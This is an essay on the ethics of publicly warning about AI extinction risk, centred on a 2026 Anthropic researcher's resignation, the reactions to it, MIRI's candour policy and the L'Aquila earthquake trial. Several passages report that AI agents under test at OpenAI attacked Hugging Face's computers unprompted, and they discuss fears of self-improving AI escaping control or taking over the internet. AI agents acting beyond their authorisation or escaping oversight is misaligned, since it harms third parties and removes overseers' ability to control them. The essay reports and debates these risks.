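# The ethics of telling the public and young people about grim AI forecasts

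## What grim AI forecasts are and how they reached the public

A grim AI forecast is a public statement that artificial intelligence is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, or has a substantial chance of doing so. Some people who build AI systems have made such statements for years, mostly to one another and a small circle of readers. In September 2026, a few of their posts reached a mass audience within two days.

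Someone who believes that a danger threatens everyone has a reason to say so, since people cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. But grim AI forecasts can frighten people badly. Listeners must also decide whether to trust a judgement they cannot check, and most of them can do little about the danger. These concerns are more serious when the listener is a child or a student deciding what to study.

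### The vocabulary

People in the field call a person's own probability that AI causes such a catastrophe their p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they don't all mean the same event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed several prominent people's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk puts "the risk" at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may or may not mean extinction. Axios reported no time frame for any of these estimates, and a 10% chance within ten years is a very different claim from a 10% chance ever.

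No one has a record of past AI catastrophes to count from, so these numbers measure belief. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). When the question specified that humanity loses control of AI, the answer rose to 10%. The narrower event got the higher number, which suggests that people hold such figures loosely.

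A timeline is a forecast of when AI will match or far exceed human abilities, and a short timeline puts that within a few years. Researchers call an AI that far exceeds human abilities superintelligence. A short timeline is not necessarily grim, since a person can expect superintelligence by 2029 and expect it to go well. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people intend.

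### Four things a speaker may be doing

Arguments about grim forecasts often go wrong because the two sides are talking about different acts. One such act is stating a probability, such as "greater than 10% within the next decade." This is a claim about the world, and a listener can ask for the reasoning behind it.

Voicing despair is different because it conveys the speaker's state of mind. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of posts by AI researchers, includes posts that come close. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but found the current pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". Both men were voicing fear, whereas someone voicing despair also tells the listener that nothing will help.

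A speaker who gives personal advice tells particular people what to do with their lives. The forecast alone cannot support such advice, because the adviser also needs to know what each listener wants, what they can reasonably give up, and what will happen to them if the forecast is wrong. A recruiter asks people to join a cause or take up a line of work, and benefits if they agree. A student group that opens an evening with extinction odds and closes it with application forms is recruiting, even if its members sincerely believe the odds.

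One post can do several of these things at once, but an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, someone can consistently think that a lab scientist should publish a probability but should not tell a nineteen-year-old to leave university because of it.

### Why some researchers expect catastrophe and others do not

The case for alarm is roughly that AI systems are beginning to do the research that produces better AI systems. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could yield superintelligence faster than people can understand or contain it, and nobody yet knows how to align such a system. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has publicly described existing techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a reliable solution is only a year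 or two away, and argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Meanwhile, each company fears that if it stops, a less careful rival will build superintelligence first.

Sceptics mostly criticise the reasoning behind these forecasts. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that a forecast of dangerous capabilities by 2030 is not a forecast of extinction by 2030. Someone would have to deploy those capabilities, which would then have to defeat the safeguards and eliminate humanity, and each step needs its own argument. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard and that more mundane harms are far more likely. These objections count more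 against precise dates and numbers than against the claim that the danger is real, and Davila Montenegro accepts that catastrophic AI risk deserves investigation.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, a group of AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. That month, employees of frontier AI companies began signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Eventually 1,386 employees signed, but the statement drew far less attention than what followed in September.

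On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first stage of building a language model), announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

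In the third post in the thread, Coxon wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. He gave no probability of his own. A later post, quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Coxon also addressed his former colleagues, who had inside knowledge and some power to act on his advice. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

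Coxon's charge was narrower than many summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure around it, not fake. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the race would force on it later. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly".

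Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than an hour and a half after the thread went up. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks then said, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees were more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported all three statements.

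### The audience

Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. However, X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views about a day and a half after the resignation. Even with a generous discount for repeat views, the audience was far larger than for earlier warnings. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

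Coxon's message was not new, and writers at the technology site Gizmodo said they were "gobsmacked" by the reaction to it. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why this warning drew so much attention. Current employees publicly confirmed the claim, with Hubinger giving a number, and the public was already angry at the industry over data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief gains plausibility simply because people keep encountering it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right, or that Leike and Sharma were any less so.

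### Company heads and politicians respond

Members of Congress reacted within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who strongly advocates beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

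On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, began with the diseases AI might cure and with his father, who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Then came the warning: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons, the onset of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

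- outside evaluators working inside each frontier lab, to which Anthropic committed itself at once
- common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments

*'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk, who runs a rival lab, wrote "Dario is right". The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). They agreed on the danger but differed widely on the remedy, since Amodei had explicitly written in his essay that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

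President Trump responded with a burst of posts on Monday 14 September. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China was behind the efforts to limit AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, named himself the "Hoax Buster", and grouped the fear of AI with climate change and the Russia investigation. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles and told the crowd over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang has also called the risks overblown. The week before, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had suggested with his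 podcast co-hosts that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop".

Critics have questioned the motives behind the warnings, but for different reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Axios cites other critics who think that the labs want regulation because it would favour them as incumbents, and that talk of extinction makes their products look powerful just before they sell shares to the public. Coxon's circumstances count somewhat against this second explanation, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI.

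### How the press told it

Coxon was on CNN by Wednesday night, and on the BBC the same day Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. Axios explained that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Both readings are fair, and someone who posts the number on X cannot control which one the public adopts.

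Some details changed as the story spread. Coxon had written of "the end of the decade", about four years away, and Hubinger of "the next decade", which runs to 2036. In the body of the article, paddo quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary gives his estimate as over 10% "this decade", which more than halves the time people would think they had.

Some commentators rejected the warning outright. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) called the claim "absolutely preposterous". Others accepted that the fear was sincere but objected to how it was communicated. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) accused Coxon of failing to say what people should do about the threat.

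### Three positions

Three answers have emerged to the question of how to speak about AI's dangers. Those who favor plain warnings hold that people who believe the danger is real should describe it publicly in the words they use among themselves. Coxon's complaint about executives who soften their language for the press reflects this view, as does the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's impatience with Amodei. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and objects that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it.

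People who would hold back frightening forecasts think a forecast should meet some standard before it goes to the general public, such as having firmer evidence, giving listeners something to do, or having an audience able to bear it. Davila Montenegro leans this way, finding no defensible basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science.

Amodei describes the good future first, then presents the danger as an obstacle to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason for this beyond tone. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do.

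Someone convinced that the danger is real could hold any of the three positions. The positions differ on what that person owes a listener who cannot check the forecast or do much about it.

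## The case for warning people plainly

Jacob Coxon's charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" rests on consent. People can bet their own money without anyone's permission, but AI researchers who see a 10% chance of killing everyone and carry on are betting the lives of other people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it. If executives also hide their fears from the press, as Coxon claims, then the public, which has the most at stake, is also the least informed about the odds.

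Advocates of plain warnings conclude that people have a right to know about such a risk and to refuse it. If the builders of a technology think it may kill everyone, that is worth knowing even if they are mistaken. A sceptic may object that a forecast is only an opinion, and that nobody has a right to hear every expert's fears. But drivers would want to know if a bridge's own engineer gave it a one-in-ten chance of collapse, even if other engineers disagreed.

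Refusing is harder here than for a driver, who can take another road, because nobody can individually opt out of a world with superintelligence in it. People can only refuse together, through laws and treaties, so the argument from consent quickly becomes political. People won't demand those laws and treaties for a danger they have never heard of.

### MIRI's policy of candour

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, spent most of two decades on technical alignment research. It then decided that the research would probably not succeed in time, and turned to persuading governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In May 2024, it published a communications strategy in which Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, explained how it would speak (MIRI, 2024).

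Duleba argued that legislators work by compromise, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive will usually be too weak to do so. They will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore mainly addresses policymakers, but it also wants to reach the public because elected officials like to please voters.

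Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save MIRI's credibility for when it counted. She declined: "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." She wrote that plenty of organisations were already being diplomatic, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while giving the public a "watered-down version". She also thought that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a shutdown. She accepted that some people would stop inviting MIRI in the short term.

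The last of her reasons is the strongest, but it depends on what MIRI is asking for. Someone who wants companies to publish safety reports can argue for that without mentioning extinction. Her claim about private agreement is hard to check because she named nobody, although Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon supports it for at least one company. MIRI's staff could also honestly tell "the truth as we know it" and still be wrong, and Duleba wanted to keep talking to technical audiences partly because they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

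### Why softened warnings can mislead

MIRI president Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, accuses much of his own field of cowardice. He judges speakers by whether they have "straightforwardly named the key issue" as they see it, not by their tone. They can still be courteous, admit uncertainty and tell a senator that he is free to disagree.

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone fails this test if they tell a legislator only that AI might help terrorists make bioweapons. The statement may be true, but it misleads the legislator about what the speaker fears. Soares also objects when people who think the danger is substantial say that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that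 future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it in 2024, a friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thinks the bill was too mild to be believed. In his view, nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians looked for another motive and treated the issue as ordinary regulation of a young industry. He cites Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench the big companies.

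Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both readings and so supports neither. He puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. But most elected officials they approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. The book's reception is thin evidence for a strategy that has to win votes, because endorsing a book commits a person to much less than casting a vote.

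Other safety researchers disputed his account in the comments. One argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the debate. Soares might have predicted Cruz's change of tone after Coxon's thread, but the change also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, so his critics' explanation fits just as well.

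### When a warning is worth its cost

Even a strong believer in candour doesn't think people should announce every danger they can imagine. A simple condition for a duty to warn weighs what a warning might save against what it costs. A person should warn when:

**p × e × L > C**

Here p is the probability of the harm if nobody warns, and e is the chance that the warning averts a harm that would otherwise happen. L is the size of the loss. C is the damage done by warning, which includes fear, wasted precautions and the credibility a speaker loses if nothing happens.

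Suppose the probability of human extinction from AI is 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's estimate. If eight billion people have about forty years left each, extinction would take away 320 billion years of life. If one insider's warning has a one-in-a-million chance of averting it, the expected saving is 0.1 × 0.000001 × 320 billion, or 32,000 years. If the warning also frightens ten million people, and each loses the equivalent of one day of life to worry, the total loss is about 27,400 years. On these assumptions, the insider should speak, though the benefit only slightly exceeds the harm.

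The values for e and C are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the answer:

| Assumption (p = 10% throughout) | Years saved (p × e × L) | Years lost (C) | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e is 1 in a million, one day lost each | 32,000 | 27,400 | Yes, barely |
| e is 1 in 100,000, one day lost each | 320,000 | 27,400 | Yes |
| e is 1 in 10 million, one day lost each | 3,200 | 27,400 | No |
| e is 1 in a million, two days lost each | 32,000 | 54,800 | No |

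A lower p can also change the answer in a close case. If p is 5%, the saving falls to 16,000 years and the insider should keep quiet. But the best-known estimates of p from people who take the danger seriously mostly lie between 5% and 25%, a fivefold range, while reasonable people could put e anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in a billion.

This is why people who agree about the danger can disagree sharply about how to discuss it. Dario Amodei's 25% is well above the 10% that Hubinger gave as a minimum, yet Amodei is the one who leads with hope. People who favour plain warnings tend to think that public pressure can slow AI development and that most people cope with bad news, which makes e high and C low. People who would hold back think that most listeners can do little and that the message may hurt them. Those who lead with hope expect a hopeful framing to both raise e and lower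 C. Someone who puts p at one in a million disagrees with all three groups about the danger itself, not about how to discuss it.

A warning can also make matters worse, in which case e is negative. One commenter on Soares's post, who leaned towards a 25% risk, would not simply say that the race "should stop", because a badly designed stop could do great harm. The commenter compared saying so to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime should stop, when much depended on how it ended.

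A more basic weakness of the condition is that, because L is so large, it would favour a lie whenever the lie raised e enough. Advocates of candour therefore need a separate commitment to honesty, which MIRI has. They can also appeal to the right to know, which doesn't depend on e, since people may want to know about a danger they can't avert, if only to decide how to spend their time.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

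In L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, officials reassured people when they should have told them about a risk. A swarm of small tremors began there in October 2008 and continued for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that seismologists don't accept.

Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, reconstruct what happened next from the trial documents. On 30 March 2009 Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, arranged for leading scientists to meet in L'Aquila. On the telephone he called the meeting a "media move" intended "to reassure and calm people". The next day his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television station that there was no danger and recommended a glass of the local wine. He said the situation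 was favourable because the tremors were discharging energy, an idea most scientists reject.

*Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) places his interview after the scientists' meeting, but the trial documents place it before. In that case, he could not have been reporting the meeting's conclusions, which were more guarded. The seismologist Enzo Boschi told the meeting that a great earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. The scientists issued no formal statement afterwards, and broadcasters ran the interview.

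Hall (2011), in *At fault?*, tells the story of Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon whose father had always taken the family outdoors after a tremor. A strong shock hit the city shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, and Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside. The official assurances persuaded him that they should stay in. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building and killed his wife and daughter, who were among 309 people who died. For families like his, the assurances were worse than silence because they persuaded people to give up a precaution they already took.

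The condition for a duty to warn is easier to apply here than to AI. An analysis of three other Italian areas, which Hall cites, found that a medium-sized shock in a swarm precedes a major earthquake within days about 2% of the time. If a warning had a 50% chance of saving each of the 309 victims, it would save about three lives on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 309). That might not justify moving a city of more than 70,000 people outdoors for several nights, given that 98% of such alarms would be false. But officials could have said, with almost no expense or disruption, that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that people who normally slept outside after a shock should keep doing so. Vittorini asked for little more, according to Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial-for Failing to Communicate Well?*: "All we wanted was clearer information on risks in order to make our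 choices".

### What the Italian courts decided

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. Much of the world's press, and more than 5,000 scientists who signed a protest letter, mistakenly believed that the seven were charged with failing to predict the earthquake. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) concludes that the court tried them as public officials who had misled people, not as scientists. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

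In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the deaths, cleared him over the other 16, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the outcome a year later.

The appeal judges accepted that official reassurance had led some of the victims to stay indoors, but they blamed only De Bernardinis, according to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015). An official in Italy can therefore be criminally responsible for falsely reassuring the public. The courts held that the scientists' job was to give the department sound advice and that the department's job was to inform the public. They did not find that scientists have a duty to warn the public. The judges also saw no reason to think that the swarm had raised the risk, a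 view that the seismologist Francesco Mulargia called "scientifically false".

Some bereaved families wanted a stricter standard. Maurizio Cora, who lost his wife and two daughters, held all seven responsible. He argued that their job was to tell people about the risk (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). Cora has a moral point that the law did not recognise. An expert who hears an official reassure people with a claim the expert knows is false should correct it. AI researchers are in a similar position when their executives play down the danger in public.

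However, the case supports honest forecasts more than alarming ones. Giuliani raised the alarm, but he expected the earthquake to strike Sulmona, a different town. EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) suggests that the convictions made some scientists so cautious that they issued false or exaggerated alarms, which harmed society. Before the trial, the incentives had favoured reassurance. *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) argues that officials in countries such as Italy had sometimes played down risks and faced few consequences if they were wrong.

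### Whether a warning needs a remedy

L'Aquila's residents could protect themselves by walking outside, but Coxon's readers had no such option, which is the basis of Forlini's complaint in Fortune. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini found no answer in Coxon's thread. He had not named a project to shut down, a law to pass or a leader who should resign, and she thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change.

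Forlini also wanted evidence, such as emails or specific cases in which executives had ignored warning signs. This complaint is separate from the lack of a remedy, because evidence would help readers judge p, while a remedy would raise e. Her request is reasonable, since Coxon was asking people to trust his account of what insiders believe. She also gave him credit, suggesting that a thread so light on detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

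The usual reply to the demand that warnings come with remedies is that the person who discovers a danger often can't fix it. But Hubinger, as Stanciuc stresses, is responsible for the work he was describing. If only people with a solution could speak, experts would be silenced most when a problem was at its worst. Hubinger would have had to keep quiet about Anthropic's lack of a plan, which was what the public most needed to know.

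People who hear a warning may also have remedies that the speaker lacks. Coxon aimed his main appeal at lab researchers, who could refuse to start a dangerous training run or demand different conditions. Within days Amodei had published his plan, Sanders had promised his bill, and people on social media were telling one another to call their legislators. Coxon wrote none of these proposals, but they might have come later, or not at all, if he had waited to speak until he had his own.

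This reply works only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. It is convincing when lab staff and senators read the thread, but less so when the reader is frightened and has no vote or connection to the industry. MIRI would answer that legislators respond to voters, so the wider audience matters even if each member has little power. That may be true of adults, but it gives little reason to warn a twelve-year-old, who cannot vote.

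Speakers can easily meet part of Forlini's objection. *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide for supporters from the campaign group ControlAI, advises them to explain the danger, point to industries that governments already regulate for safety, and finish with concrete next steps. Speakers who believe in those steps lose nothing by adding them, but those who don't should say so, as Hubinger did, because offering a remedy they privately think is useless misleads people in the same way as softening the warning.

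## The case for holding back

An honest warning can do more harm than good, even if it tells people what to do. People who urge restraint argue that bleak forecasts make listeners give up, that companies that warn about AI while building it are insincere, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and that a few listeners may turn to violence. Newspaper columns often treat these four reasons as one. The charge of insincerity applies only to people who profit from AI, but the other three would be concerns even if every speaker were honest and had nothing to gain.

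### Despair

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. He and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared the people who spread such forecasts to apocalyptic cults, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*.

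LeCun doesn't think people should dismiss a risk because it frightens them, and he accepts that fear can drive people to look for solutions. But he thinks talk of inevitable doom has the opposite effect: "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". People with technical skills can at least hope for a technical fix, but most listeners can't contribute to one, so they feel powerless and sometimes angry.

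LeCun and Chollet were reacting to messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Members described "months of grief", trouble sleeping and eating, and six months of panic about saving their families. If forecasts often do this to people, the case for warning is weaker for two reasons. The distress adds to the downsides of warning (C in the condition for a duty to warn), and people who have given up don't call their legislators, which lowers the chance that the warning averts anything (e).

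However, the people in that chat were distressed but had not given up, since they had joined a campaign. LeCun also complains that a small number of radicals, funded by "wealthy-yet-terrified donors", have a major influence on policymakers, and people who are just awaiting their fate don't try to influence policy. He may mean that the donors are active and ordinary readers are passive. That could be true, but a few screenshots of the chat are poor evidence about ordinary readers, and experiments can test the claim much better.

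Chollet's example is more worrying, because people who stop saving may be short of money for decades. But a 10% chance of extinction gives them no good reason to stop, since it leaves a 90% chance that they will need the money. They are treating a possibility as a certainty, and a speaker can make that mistake less likely by also stating the odds of survival. Chollet also hears from people who have stopped saving because they expect AI to bring "an Eden of abundance and bliss". His examples therefore count against overconfident predictions in general, both grim and optimistic.

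The charge of spreading despair is strongest against speakers who present doom as certain. Giving a probability and naming a law worth supporting weakens the charge, though some listeners will despair anyway.

### Companies that warn while they build

In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers existed. Newport thinks AI companies talk this way, and he calls it "doom trolling". He lost patience after an Anthropic report about AI agents that might improve themselves beyond human control.

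Newport argues that if AI companies truly believe their products might cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and do everything they can to stop the other labs. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich their shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary companies by explaining the benefits of their products, justifying the downsides, and affirming that they do not intend to cause existential damage.

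Critics can charge that the warnings work as advertising without accusing the speaker of lying. Serazio (2026) also makes this charge in *AI "might kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he objects that the labs now use the danger as their reason for building, arguing that if conscientious people don't develop the technology, worse people will. In at least one case the warning was an advertisement. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial Anthropic released in July about asking the "hard questions".

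Newport's account of the motives is milder than his label. In an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he accepted that companies might be seeking hype and favourable regulation, and added that such talk attracts engineers who already see AI as the start of the end times. But he thought the main explanation was simply that people in Silicon Valley talk this way. He also said that the companies' leaders predicted for months that AI would wipe out white-collar jobs. They backed away from this around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public, and then heavily emphasised superintelligence instead. This suggests that commercial pressure affects what the companies say. But it doesn't fit the marketing theory well, because if fear reliably helped sales, the leaders would have had no reason to drop a frightening prediction just before a share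 sale.

The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a company believes in the danger but thinks quitting would make things worse. Suppose a lab's leaders put the risk at 10% if they stay in the race and at 12% if they leave it to less careful rivals. They could sincerely warn the public and keep building. Newport replies that no accepted principle of product safety allows a company to sell something harmful because a foreign competitor will sell it too. That is a serious objection to building the technology, and the leaders have a strong incentive to overrate their carefulness. But neither point shows that they are lying. Coxon shared the objection without doubting his former colleagues' sincerity.

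Newport's complaint is therefore mostly about what the companies make. Once they have decided to make it, the public is better off knowing what they fear. A reader who commented on his essay pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew their business posed grave risks, and went to great lengths to hide them. Their silence spared people some anxiety, but they don't deserve credit for it. The reassurance Newport wants instead could repeat the mistake officials made in L'Aquila. He assured his readers that companies could build very useful AI products without any fear of moving towards massive harm, and the next month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

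Even a thoroughly cynical company cannot make a danger unreal by warning about it. How much a listener should learn from a warning depends on this ratio:

**P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)**

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is worthless as evidence. A listener should return to what they believed before hearing it, because the warning gives them no reason to think the danger is smaller either.

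They can also look for people who don't profit from the warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives several kinds of evidence that the industry did not invent the fear. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Such numbers may be unreliable, but a sales motive doesn't explain them. In 2013, when he had no job in the industry, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander adds that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs a $3 billion AI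 company, so a financial interest is as much a reason to dismiss his reassurance as to dismiss Amodei's warnings.

Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false", which goes a little too far. His evidence refutes the theory that the companies made the danger up, but it can't show that no company ever timed or worded a warning for profit. Sincere people can also have a conflict of interest. The ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and the falling sky* that such conflicts can bias people's judgement without their noticing, and that the public should be wary of relying on AI companies for ethical guidance.

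The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, sensibly suggests ignoring attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those motives bear on the credibility of what they say. By that rule, listeners should discount a warning in a company's advertisement or product report. They should discount Hinton's much less, because he left Google to speak freely, and Coxon's only somewhat less, because he still has a stake in OpenAI.

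The public may distrust even honest speakers because of the industry's reputation. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, argues that after years of inflated claims, citizens no longer know what to believe. He recalls Bill Gates promising in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years, and Musk predicting about fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Forecasts of a 10% risk are harder to refute than these promises, since the forecasters expect nothing to happen nine times out of ten. But many people will forget the probability and remember only the alarm, so each quiet year may make the next warning less credible, whoever gives it.

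### Harms that are already here

Jecker and her co-authors begin with a Buddhist story about a hare. A ripe fruit falls on its head, it decides the earth is ending, and it starts a stampede that would have carried all the animals into the sea if a lion had not calmed them. In the same way, they argue, headlines about extinction draw attention away from people AI is hurting now.

Jecker and colleagues give several examples. In one preliminary study, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. A US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. In Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, the average household generates no digital data, so developers who train AI on such data are likely to overlook the needs of such households. Jecker and colleagues also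 think it is inconsistent to halt AI because of the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections.

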